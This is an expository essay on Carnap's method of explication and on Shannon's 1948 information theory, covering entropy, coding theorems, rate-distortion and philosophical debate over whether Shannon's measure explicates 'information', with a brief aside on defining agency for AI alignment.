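# Shannon's theory of information, the exclusion of meaning, and the definition of agency

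## What is an explication?

Explication means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve some of the same purposes. Physicists did this when they replaced "warm" and "cold" with temperature, and the logician Alfred Tarski did it for the word "true" as applied to sentences. The name and the standard account of the method come from the Vienna Circle philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He set out the account in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which also appeared in Czech translation as *O explikaci* (Carnap 1968). He called the vague concept the explicandum and the exact one the explicatum.

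Carnap needed explication for a book on probability. Scientists often say that an experiment confirms a theory, or that current data support quantum theory more strongly than the data available twenty years earlier. Their colleagues understand them well enough, but nobody had defined "confirms" exactly. Carnap wanted a theory of confirmation, so he opened the book by asking what it takes to replace a vague concept with an exact one.

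### Clarify, then replace

Before proposing anything exact, one has to make clear which use of a word is at issue. Carnap does this informally, with examples, counterexamples and rough explanations. Someone who wants to explicate "salt" might say that she means the stuff in the kitchen and not the chemist's much wider class of salts. This only identifies the meaning she wants to explicate. She gives an explication when she proposes "sodium chloride". Likewise, saying that "true" is meant as in a courtroom, and not as in "a true friend", does not yet define it.

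For this stage, Carnap counted a term as clear enough in practice if the listener can predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He thought philosophers very often failed to meet even this standard. They ask what causality, life, or justice is and begin to answer without checking that they and their readers understand the question in the same way.

Then someone proposes an explicatum by stating explicit rules for its use, typically in a definition. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues from Carnap's later replies to his critics that Carnap allowed these rules to be stated in ordinary scientific prose, and that the many commentators who thought he required a formal language misread him. The rules can also be given by means other than a definition, such as a set of postulates.

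Carnap judged the result by four requirements:

1. Similarity. In most cases where people have used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum instead. Carnap did not ask for close similarity, and he allowed considerable differences.
2. Exactness. The rules for the explicatum are explicit enough to give it a place in a connected system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. The explicatum helps people to formulate many general statements. These are empirical laws if the concept is an empirical one, and theorems if it is a logical one.
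4. Simplicity. The explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Fruitfulness matters much more than simplicity, which does little more than break ties, but Carnap left fruitfulness underexplained. He gave no rule for counting general statements, a gap noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, so anyone can pad a list of them with trivial variants. Maher's (2010) *Explication of Inductive Probability* offers a version of the requirement that is easier to apply, namely that the explicatum should permit generalizations without exceptions.

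Carnap's favourite way to make a concept more fruitful was to make it numerical. Everyday speech sorts things into warm and cold, and compares them as warmer or colder. A thermometer gives each thing a numerical temperature, and with numbers one can write laws that connect temperature to pressure or volume. The exact concept also makes distinctions that the old words didn't, such as between baths 0.04 degrees apart, so the differences Carnap allowed between a concept and its replacement include additions as well as losses.

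### Why an explicatum is neither true nor false

If someone asks what 3 times 5 is, both the question and the answer are exact, and the answer is right or wrong. In an explication, the explicatum is exact but the explicandum is not. If anybody could state the explicandum exactly, there would be no need to explicate it. Because the explicatum has nothing definite to match, Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether a proposed explicatum is correct. One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

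The purpose of an explication sets conditions that a proposed definition can fail, so one can't define a word however one pleases. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this with the ordered pair, a mathematical object that records two things in a fixed order. Mathematicians require just one thing of it, that (x, y) equals (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. The set {x, y} fails because {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set, so the order is lost. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, which identifies (x, y) with the set {{x}, {x, y}}, passes. Other definitions pass too, so choosing one does not mean discovering what ordered pairs really are.

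One explicandum can have several good explicata at the same time, perhaps for different purposes, and an explicatum can later become an explicandum when someone needs more exactness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* treats this open-endedness as characteristic of Carnap's method, although Carnap did not discuss it much.

### Fish and Piscis

Carnap's best-known example is the word "fish", which in its older use meant, roughly, an animal that lives in the water. That use survives in "starfish", "crayfish" and "shellfish". According to The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, the Oxford English Dictionary still records it as a popular sense, alongside a scientific sense that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Carnap called the scientific concept Piscis, which excludes whales and seals, to distinguish it from the older concept, Fish, which includes them.

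Carnap thought that zoologists changed a rule of language, rather than discovering a fact, when they stopped counting whales as fish. People who had called a whale a fish meant that it lived in the water, and they were right. Facts about animals motivated the change but did not force it. Zoologists could have kept a broader concept that included whales and seals, defined just as exactly and far more similar to the everyday one.

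Zoologists passed over the concept of an animal that lives in water because it would have been nearly useless to them. Such animals have little else in common. Almost any generalization about them fails, since whales breathe air and have warm blood, and crabs have no backbone. Zoologists can make generalizations that hold for every member of Piscis, the class of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Piscis departs from ordinary usage even in clear cases, since nobody had been in doubt about calling whales fish, and this makes it a better scientific concept.

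The example fits poorly with Carnap's later claim, made in 1963, that greater precision is the only essential requirement on an explicatum. The broader concept that the zoologists rejected would also have been exact, so exactness cannot be the reason to prefer Piscis. Brun argues that Piscis would be the better concept for zoology even if it were as vague as Fish, because its fruitfulness comes from the changed list of animals. He would therefore require only that an explicatum be no vaguer than the concept it replaces. That seems right, at least for this case.

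The everyday word "fish" did not become wrong when zoologists introduced the concept Piscis, and fishmongers have no use for the new concept. Similarly, botanists' concept of berry includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, which works in botany but not in cooking.

The 2006 definition of "planet" is a more recent case of the same mixture of fact and decision. Astronomers had found several bodies orbiting the Sun that resembled the nine accepted planets, and no binding definition settled whether they were planets too. The International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The other eight kept their status, so the word still applied to most of the bodies it had covered before.

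### What a fruitful concept may cost

In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (2015), Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck doubt that an explicatum can have plenty of both similarity and fruitfulness, as Carnap's list of requirements seems to assume. They argue, roughly, that an explicatum is fruitful when people can use it to learn something they could not have learned, or not so easily, with the explicandum alone. This requires some mismatch between the two concepts, while similarity requires them to match. On this view, a fruitful explication aims at the mismatch rather than merely tolerating it.

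Their history of the deductive argument shows how the losses can accumulate. Debaters in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including analogy, induction and example. Aristotle defined the *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what has been laid down, which excluded all three. He then built a rigorous system that covered only arguments with two premises, in which every sentence has one of four forms, such as "All A is B" or "Some A is not B". Each step made the theory more exact but left it covering fewer of the arguments people make.

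An older puzzle, the paradox of analysis, lies behind this. It seems that a correct analysis must give back the same concept and so tell us nothing, while an informative analysis must change the concept and so be incorrect. Carnap responded by requiring similarity instead of identity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that this eases the puzzle without removing it, since the new concept must still be somewhat similar to the old one to count as its explicatum. They acknowledge a referee's suggestion that they had found an ordinary trade-off between two criteria, but they keep the word "paradox".

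The referee's reading looks the safer one, because fruitfulness does not always cost much similarity. Take Carnap's own subject, confirmation. When a scientist says that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, she may mean that H is now probably true, or only that E has raised its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both explicata in terms of the probability P:

- Absolute confirmation: P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is greater than some fixed threshold.
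- Incremental confirmation: P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability that H had without E.

Suppose the threshold is one half and a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The result confirms the diagnosis in the incremental sense but not in the absolute sense. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurdity to the fact that some of the principles hold for the absolute sense and others for the incremental one. Distinguishing the two senses is a gain, and it departs little from existing usage, since each explicatum keeps a sense that scientists already gave the word.

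Dutilh Novaes and Reck leave room for such cases. They locate the mismatch in what people can find out with a concept, not directly in its meaning. A concept can then apply to all the same things as before and still be more fruitful, because it is now connected to a developed theory, here the theory of probability. Making an explicatum more fruitful *may* move it far from ordinary usage, as it did with Piscis, but how far has to be examined case by case.

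An explication's distance from the original concept need not be a fault. Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate this with an example from psychology. In a typical study among the twenty that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. Each counsellor had a 45-minute interview with the student, school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Dutilh Novaes and Reck grant that such a formula is not strictly an explication, but the case is relevant to what is lost by leaving things out. The formula could ignore most of the counsellors' information because it still predicted what they were trying to predict.

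P. F. Strawson, the Oxford philosopher, thought that explication often fails on this point. To lay down exact rules for scientific use, he wrote in 1963, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied that many of these problems arise only from the looseness of ordinary language, and that nothing is lost when a clearer language makes them vanish. According to Brun, Strawson's objection does no harm where the explicatum can do the job people wanted done, but he is right that explication is the wrong method where the everyday concept is itself the thing under study.

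### Information and agency

"Information" looks like an extreme case of an explication that gains exactness and usefulness by departing from the ordinary concept. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made "amount of information" exact by setting aside what messages mean, which most people would have named first as part of information. His definition led to a large and useful body of theorems.

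Some AI alignment researchers hope to do something comparable for agency, the property of acting in pursuit of goals, which still lacks an exact definition. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, or at least no harmful ones. An exact concept of agency, with theorems about the systems it covers, would clearly help with that work.

Zoologists lost nothing they needed when they excluded whales from Piscis, because they could still study them as mammals. But a useful formal theory of agency might have to narrow the concept as sharply as Shannon narrowed information, and it might exclude the part that people trying to align AI systems need.

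## What did Shannon leave out in 1948, and what did that make possible?

Telegraph engineers had begun to set meaning aside more than twenty years before Shannon did, because they needed to know how much their wires could carry. In *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924), Harry Nyquist, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, studied the speed at which a telegraph could transmit what he called "intelligence". He measured this speed as the number of characters sent per unit of time, whatever they spelled. An ordinary telegraph line used two values of current, on and off. With four values, one signal element can carry as much as two on-off elements, and with eight values, as much as three. The speed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of values. History of Information's *Nyquist Develops a Logarithmic Law for Communication* credits Nyquist with first stating such a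 law.

In *Transmission of Information* (1928), Ralph Hartley of Bell Telephone Laboratories sought a measure of information "based on physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". He called information "a very elastic term" and said he would first have to give it a more specific meaning (quoted in The Information Philosopher, *Ralph Hartley*). He then described communication as a series of selections. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word eliminates other fruit and all other objects, the second directs attention to some property of apples, and the third eliminates the other colours.

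Hartley's measure of information depends only on symbols. A sender who makes N selections from an alphabet of S symbols can produce S^N different messages, and Hartley took the logarithm of that number, N log S, as the quantity of information. According to *A History of the Theory of Information* (Cherry, 1951), Hartley rejected meaning as a merely subjective factor.

Hartley's formula counts every sequence of symbols equally, including gibberish, although telegraphers had known for a century that some letters are used more than others. Samuel Morse gave the shortest signals to the most common letters, which he identified from the stocks of type in a printer's office. Cherry reports that Morse found 12,000 pieces for E and 200 for Z. Excluding meaning was already an old idea by 1948, and by itself it had led to a measure of information and a useful law, that the information a line can transmit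 is proportional to its range of frequencies multiplied by the time available. Shannon's coding theorems also needed probabilities, both for the messages and for the noise.

### One message out of a set

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided a communication system into five parts:

1. An information source produces a message, such as a sequence of letters, a sound or a moving picture.
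2. A transmitter turns the message into a signal.
3. A channel carries the signal. It may be a pair of wires, a beam of light or a band of radio frequencies, and noise may alter the signal on the way.
4. A receiver reconstructs the message from the signal.
5. A destination, which may be a person or a thing, gets the message.

Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to physical or conceptual things, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer needs to consider only that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. She has to build the system before anyone has chosen a message, so it must work for all of them. A telephone line, for example, has to carry whatever the callers say.

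Shannon's reason for leaving out meaning is more modest than Hartley's. Hartley's reason, that meaning is subjective, would count against using it in any exact theory. Shannon relied only on what a designer can know in advance, which leaves open whether meaning matters for other purposes and whether someone else could measure it.

The designer doesn't know which message will come, but she usually knows that some are more likely than others. Shannon therefore represented the source as a random process that produces one symbol after another, with probabilities that may depend on the symbols before. To show how closely such a process can resemble English, he used a book to generate imitations. He opened the book at random and wrote down a word, opened it elsewhere and read until he met the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the search with that new word, and so on.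 One result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

The sequence means nothing, although each pair of neighbouring words comes from real prose. Meaning still affects which pairs appear, since people write "English writer" more often than "English frontal" partly because of what the words mean. Shannon used the frequencies and did not need to ask what caused them.

### Entropy from three requirements

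Shannon wanted a number H that measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome when she knows only the probabilities p1, p2, …, pn of the possible outcomes. He asked for three properties:

1. H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump.
2. If all n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. If one breaks a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of the values of H for the parts.

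To illustrate the third requirement, suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can first toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two. Half the time, this leaves a second choice, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The requirement is that H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

Only one formula has all three properties, apart from the choice of unit. To see why, start with equally likely outcomes and write A(n) for the value of H when there are n of them. A choice among eight outcomes is the same as three successive choices between two, so A(8) = 3A(2). In general, A(s^m) = mA(s). Logarithms behave like this, and the second requirement rules out anything else. Take any two whole numbers s and t greater than 1, and a large number n. Then t^n lies between two neighbouring powers of s:

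s^m ≤ t^n < s^(m+1)

Taking logarithms and dividing by n log s shows that log t / log s lies between m/n and (m+1)/n. Because A increases with the number of outcomes, mA(s) ≤ nA(t) ≤ (m+1)A(s), so A(t)/A(s) lies between the same two bounds. The bounds are only 1/n apart, and n can be arbitrarily large, so the two ratios must be equal. Therefore A(t) = K log t for some positive constant K.

For unequal probabilities, imagine six equally likely tickets, of which three are red, two blue and one green. Drawing a ticket involves an uncertainty of K log 6. One can also settle the colour first and then the ticket within that colour, which gives H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K(½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1). By the third requirement the two amounts are equal, and rearranging them gives

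H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = K(½ log 2 + ⅓ log 3 + ⅙ log 6).

Each outcome of probability p contributes p log(1/p). The same argument works for any probabilities that are fractions, and the first requirement extends it to all other probabilities. The general formula is H = −K Σ p log p. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the three outcomes above have an H of about 1.46 bits.

Shannon called H the entropy of the set of probabilities because physicists already used a formula of that form in statistical mechanics. It is zero only when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, it is largest, at log n, when all are equally likely. A machine that computes the digits of π has an entropy of zero, since it can produce only one sequence. No channel is needed if a second machine at the other end can do the same calculation. If a second machine is impractical, the designer can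 ignore what she knows about the digits and treat them as random. Entropy therefore depends on which facts about the source she uses.

Shannon's derivation of H is elegant, but he said that the theory did not need it. He wrote that the "real justification" of his definitions would "reside in their implications". Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness, published two years later, is much the same idea. Whether H is an explication of the everyday word "information" is a separate question.

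### Shorter codes for likelier messages

Shannon gave the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D independently, with unequal probabilities.

| Letter | Probability p | log2(1/p) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per letter. An obvious code, 00, 01, 10 and 11, uses two binary digits for every letter. The code in the table uses one to three digits per letter and averages exactly 1.75. No letter's code is the beginning of another's, so the receiver needs no gaps between letters and can read 0110100 only as ACBA.

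The saving depends on how probable each letter is, not on what the letters stand for. If all four letters were equally likely, the same code would average 2.25 digits per letter, more than the two digits the obvious code uses.

The code reaches the entropy exactly, because the probabilities here are all powers of one half. Shannon proved that, for any source of the kind he considered, encoding long blocks of symbols together can get as close to the entropy as one likes. He stated this source-coding theorem in terms of a channel. The capacity C of a noiseless channel is the number of bits per second needed to specify which possible signal the sender chose. A teletype that sends n symbols a second from a set of 32 has a capacity of 5n bits a second. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, some code transmits its output at a rate as close as one likes to C/H symbols a second, and no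 code can exceed that limit. A channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second can transmit about 571 letters a second from the four-letter source, compared with 500 using the obvious code.

The main idea of the proof is that nearly all long messages from a source contain the letters in about the same proportions. In a long message from the four-letter source, about half of the letters will be As, a quarter will be Bs, and so on. The short message ABACABAD has exactly these proportions. Its probability is (1/2)^4 × (1/4)^2 × (1/8)^2, or 1 in 2^14, and 14 is eight letters times 1.75 bits. Similarly, a typical message of N letters has a probability of about 2^(−NH). There must be about 2^(NH) such messages, since together they have nearly all the probability.

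For messages of 1,000 letters, this makes about 2^1750 typical messages out of 2^2000 possible ones. The source almost always produces a typical message, even though these are a tiny fraction of the total. Numbering them takes about 1,750 binary digits each. Any other message gets a longer code that starts with a special signal, but such messages are so rare that they barely affect the average length. No encoding can average more than C/H letters a second, because an encoding that the receiver can undo has the same entropy as the source, and the channel carries at most C bits a second.

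### Reliable communication over a noisy channel

Suppose a source produces 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. The receiver gets less than 990 bits of information a second, because it doesn't know which ten digits are wrong. Shannon showed why subtracting the errors gives the wrong rate by considering a channel so noisy that the received digits have nothing to do with the ones sent. Half of them would still be right by chance, so the subtraction would give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

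He subtracted instead the uncertainty that remains about what was sent after the receiver has seen what arrived. In the example, a received 0 leaves a probability of 0.99 that the sender sent 0 and 0.01 that she sent 1. The remaining uncertainty is therefore

0.99 log2(1/0.99) + 0.01 log2(1/0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per digit,

or 81 bits a second. The information that gets through is 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second.

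The 81 bits a second can also be understood as the capacity an observer would need to correct the receiver's errors. Suppose she sees both what went in and what came out, and tells the receiver which digits are wrong. One digit in a hundred is wrong, so her reports have an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit. Shannon proved that a separate line carrying about 81 bits a second would let her correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a line with less capacity would not.

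The quantity Shannon computed here is now called mutual information. If X is what goes into the channel and Y is what comes out, it is H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus the average uncertainty about X that remains when one knows Y. It also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy channel as the largest mutual information that any source could achieve over it. In the example, a source with equally likely digits achieves this maximum, so the capacity is 919 bits a second.

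A designer can reduce errors by repeating each digit. If she sends every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but only 333 digits of the message get through each second. With five repetitions, the error rate is about 1 in 100,000 and the speed is 200 digits a second. Further repetition makes errors rarer but pushes the speed towards zero. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that other codes can make errors as rare as the designer wants at any fixed speed below capacity, which here is 919 bits a second. No code can do this above capacity, where the uncertainty left at the receiver is at least the source's rate minus the capacity.

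The proof is a counting argument and doesn't require constructing a code. Suppose we want to send 900 bits a second over this channel, in blocks that last T seconds. There are 2^(1000T) possible sequences of digits. For each received sequence, about 2^(81T) of them could plausibly have been the one sent, because they differ from it in roughly one digit in a hundred. If we pick 2^(900T) of the possible sequences at random and let only these stand for messages, one sequence in 2^(100T) is a message.

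The receiver looks among the plausible causes of what she received, where the right message almost certainly is. The expected number of other messages there is about 2^(81T) ÷ 2^(100T), or 2^(−19T), which shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. So she almost always finds only the right message. This result is an average over all the ways of picking the messages at random, so at least one way must do as well as the average. Shannon added that nearly all of them are close to ideal.

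Shannon acknowledged that his argument does not tell an engineer which code to use, and that nobody had found an explicit code that approached the ideal, apart from some trivial and limiting cases. He also noted that good codes need long blocks, so the receiver has to wait.

Shannon gave a perfect code for one rather artificial channel, using a method he credited to Richard Hamming. Noise on this channel either leaves a block of seven digits unchanged or changes exactly one of them, and these eight possibilities are equally likely. It takes three bits to say which of the eight has happened, so at most four of the seven digits can carry the message. Hamming's code uses four digits for the message and sets the other three so that certain groups of digits add up to an even number. If noise changes a digit, some of the sums come out odd, and the pattern of odd sums gives the position of the wrong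 digit.

### How the exclusion helped

These results depend only on the probabilities of the messages. Whether A, B, C and D stand for kinds of weather, bank transactions or shades of grey, the entropy of the source is 1.75 bits and the same code is best. Shannon's examples of sources include written languages, digitised speech and digitised television, and he didn't need a separate proof for each.

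Leaving out meaning also made the proofs possible. The encoder matches typical messages to signals arbitrarily in the noiseless case and at random in the noisy case, so two telegrams that mean almost the same thing may get unrelated signals. If a code had to give similar signals to messages with similar meanings, Shannon could not have averaged over every possible assignment, and he would first have needed to know how similar the messages were in meaning.

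The theory also treats all errors alike, though some do much more harm than others. If noise changes "do not sell" to "do now sell", only one letter is wrong, but the recipient may lose a fortune. This matters little when the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity, because the designer can make all errors as rare as she likes, including the most harmful ones, without knowing which they are. I think this best explains why excluding meaning caused engineers so few problems.

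To match a source to a channel, an engineer then has to compare only two numbers, the rate at which the source generates bits and the capacity of the channel. One engineer can compress speech without knowing which line will carry it, while another protects the line against noise without knowing whether it will carry speech.

Meaning can still help people communicate by making some letters more probable than others. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, counting statistical structure over distances of up to about eight letters, meaning that about half of what people write follows from the structure of the language. One way to check this is to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If she can restore them when half are missing, the redundancy must be more than 50 per cent. She will surely use the sense of the passage to fill the gaps, but the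 estimate depends only on how many letters she gets right.

Relying on probabilities limits where the theory applies. The designer must have a statistical description of the source, and Shannon assumed for most purposes that the source is ergodic, which means roughly that every long sample of its output has the same statistics. The theorems also concern long sequences, so they are of little use to someone who will send only one short message.

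### Which errors matter

All this works when the receiver can recover the message exactly, or nearly so. A continuous quantity, such as a voltage that varies with the sound of a voice, cannot be sent exactly, because an exact value would take infinitely many binary digits. Nobody needs an exact value either, so in the last part of his paper Shannon asked how many bits per second a source requires if the reproduction only has to be good enough.

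Someone has to decide what counts as a good enough transmission. Shannon represented this standard by a function ρ(x, y), which measures how undesirable it is to receive y when x was sent. The fidelity of a system is the average of ρ over the messages sent and received. He showed that, for ergodic sources and systems, any reasonable way of judging fidelity takes this form, where "reasonable" means that judgements approach the right value as the samples get longer. One common choice for ρ is the average squared difference between the two signals. Another, for speech, is the proportion of words that listeners misinterpret. He also pointed out that his theory of discrete messages had tacitly used the proportion of wrong symbols as its fidelity criterion.

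Once someone has set a standard by choosing a criterion and how much error on it is acceptable, the theory again gives exact results. Shannon defined the rate of a source for that standard as the lowest mutual information between input and output among all communication systems that meet it. He proved that a channel with capacity at least equal to this rate can come as close as one likes to meeting the standard, and that a channel with less capacity cannot. This began what is now called rate-distortion theory, where "distortion" means the average of ρ.

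Suppose the letters A, B, C and D of the four-letter source are a weather station's reports of sun, cloud, rain and snow. A newspaper that prints all four needs 1.75 bits per report. A farmer may not need to distinguish rain from snow. For him ρ is zero when one is received as the other, so the two can share a code. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and he needs 1.5 bits. A road-clearing crew needs to know only whether it has snowed. Snow has a probability of 1/8, so the crew needs about 0.54 bits per report if the station encodes many reports together. The weather and its probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the number of bits differs only because the criterion does.

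A criterion can also allow some error. Suppose a source produces 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second and the user will accept one wrong digit in a hundred. The required rate is 919 bits a second. This is the same number as for the noisy channel, because here too the receiver doesn't know which 1 per cent of the digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. If the user accepts 11 per cent wrong digits, the rate falls to about 500 bits a second.

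For continuous signals, Shannon worked out the rate for white noise, a random signal with its power spread evenly over a band of frequencies, using squared error as the criterion. The rate is W log2(Q/N), where W is the bandwidth in cycles per second, Q the signal's average power and N the squared error the user allows. For a bandwidth of 4,000 cycles per second, the rate is about 40,000 bits a second if the allowed error is a thousandth of the signal's power, and about 27,000 if it is a hundredth. Any other signal with the same band and power needs at most this rate, so the formula also gives an upper limit for speech.

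Shannon could calculate such rates in only a few very simple cases. For speech and music, he said, the structure of the ear and brain determines the criterion implicitly. He could not write it down, though experiments could in principle find it. Calculating a rate for speech or music therefore requires facts about listeners that the theory cannot provide.

The criterion brings back some of the meaning that the 1948 paper began by excluding, since how much it matters to confuse two messages often depends on what they mean. But ρ(x, y) only compares the received message with the sent one. If the weather station reports snow on a sunny day and the report arrives unchanged, the system has transmitted a false report perfectly.

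## Is Shannon's measure an explication of information?

Shannon's measure does not distinguish a false report from a true one, although the false report misinforms whoever reads it. This is one reason to doubt that he explicated the word "information", and another is that he never claimed to. He called his paper a theory of communication, and he skipped Carnap's first stage, in which one explains by examples which use of a word is at issue. He wrote that quantities like H serve "as measures of information, choice and uncertainty" without distinguishing the three.

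Shannon's intentions don't settle whether H is an explication of information. The zoologists who narrowed "fish" were not following Carnap either, but they still replaced a vague concept with an exact one that served some of the same purposes. The remaining question is whether H serves any of the purposes for which people use the word "information", and if so, which ones.

### A telegram that reads "I love you"

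In *An Examination of Information Theory* (1955), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began by imagining a customer who writes "I love you" on a sheet of paper and wants a person 3,000 miles away to know it, quickly and cheaply. Companies compete to provide this service, and they hire engineers to improve the combination of faithfulness, delay and cost. The customer wants the recipient to understand what she meant, and the engineer can achieve that by reproducing her words, provided the recipient knows her language.

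Bar-Hillel objected to the name "information theory" for the mathematics these engineers use because it invites people to mistake a measure of signals for a measure of what the signals mean. In his telegram example, the same message tells the recipient the same thing however it is coded, but the number of binary digits needed to send it varies. A teletype with 32 symbols needs 50 digits for the ten characters of "I love you", counting spaces. If the company sells only eight stock greetings, all equally popular, three digits are enough. If half its customers choose "I love you", the best code gives that greeting one digit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, had already distinguished the statistical rarity of a signal from the information a sentence carries, and proposed measures of that information.

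The philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson thinks that the problem goes deeper than the theory's name, which engineers could have changed without changing any theorem, because "information" stands for two different concepts. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, explains the everyday noun through the verb. To inform someone is to bring her to know something she did not know before, and information is what she receives. The everyday concept therefore depends on people who can read, understand and know things, whereas the technical concept requires only mathematical and physical vocabulary. H measures how far one can compress the messages from a source, which Timpson calls "a very limited sense of quantity".

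People often introduce information theory with the caveat that it deals with the quantity of information and not its content. In *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, Timpson finds even this misleading, because it suggests that the theory at least measures how much ordinary information there is. The telegram example supports his view, since the recipient gains the same knowledge even when the number of digits falls from 50 to 1.

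But a difference between two concepts is not by itself an objection to explicating one by the other, since Fish and Piscis also differ. Timpson's argument would rule out an explication only if H and the quantities related to it could never serve any of the everyday concept's purposes, and he describes a case where they come close. A book contains information because someone has recorded sentences in it, whereas a tree contains information about past winters because the thickness of its rings is correlated with how severe the winters were. A person who knows this can infer the severity of the winters from the rings. Mutual information is a good measure of the strength of such a correlation. Timpson replies that mutual information doesn't explain why the correlation counts as information, because that also depends on people being able to learn from it. This is true, but temperature doesn't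 explain why people care about warmth either, and it is still a good explicatum.

In *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, Lombardi, Fortin and López find another weakness in Timpson's division. He tends to equate the everyday concept of information with the semantic one, information that is about something. This leaves no place for a concept that is both technical and semantic, like the one Carnap and Bar-Hillel were trying to construct.

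### One formula, several interpretations

In *What is Shannon information?*, Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2015) argue that Shannon's formalism defines a single, purely mathematical concept concerning random variables and their probabilities. It has different interpretations, and they consider each one legitimate where it is useful. The word "work" similarly lost its everyday link with the effort of a living thing and acquired a mathematical definition in mechanics.

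On the epistemic interpretation, the amount of information is how much knowledge someone can gain. On the physical interpretation, information is something that a source produces and a signal carries elsewhere. Lombardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two television sets, A and B, that receive the same broadcast but do not interact. Someone watching A can work out what B is showing, or what it is about to show if B is farther from the transmitter, so on the epistemic interpretation A carries information about B. On the physical interpretation, no information passes between them, because no signal does, and nobody can change the picture on B by manipulating A. The mutual information between the two pictures is the same on both interpretations.

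Noise is awkward for the epistemic interpretation. On the channel that flips one digit in a hundred, 81 of the 1,000 bits received each second come from the noise. It is hard to see what knowledge those 81 bits could be, yet one has to subtract them to find how much information gets through. The purely formal concept avoids this difficulty but, as Lombardi and colleagues acknowledge, it loses its link with knowledge, because it applies equally to accidental correlations, from which nobody can learn anything.

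They see support for their pluralism in *The lattice theory of information*, where Shannon (1953) observed that writers had given the word "information" many meanings, several of which probably deserved further study, and that one could hardly expect "a single concept of information" to account for all the possible applications. The remark shows that Shannon did not regard H as the only possible explicatum. It gives less support to the idea of one concept with several interpretations, because Shannon was talking about several concepts, and he went on to outline a new approach for communication problems with several sources at once. His remark is closer to Carnap's view that one explicandum can have several good explicata.

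The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov later proposed another explicatum, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A string that repeats 01 thirty times has a short program, while for sixty digits from coin tosses the shortest program is very probably one that lists them all. Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's definition worked well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to apply it to a novel, which does not come from a set of messages with known probabilities. If we treat a novel as one of two possible messages, the entropy of the source is at most one bit, however long the novel is.

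### Can the probabilities supply a meaning?

The philosopher Alistair Isaac rejects the common view that Shannon's theory has nothing to offer on content. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, starts from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Alan Turing and his colleagues there developed much the same mathematics as Shannon for a very different purpose, which was to find out what encrypted messages meant. They measured how strongly a piece of evidence e supports a hypothesis h by

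log [P(h | e) / P(h)].

This number is positive if e makes h more probable, negative if e makes it less probable, and zero if e makes no difference. Isaac lists these numbers for every possible event h and calls the list the s-vector of e. He identifies the content of e with this list.

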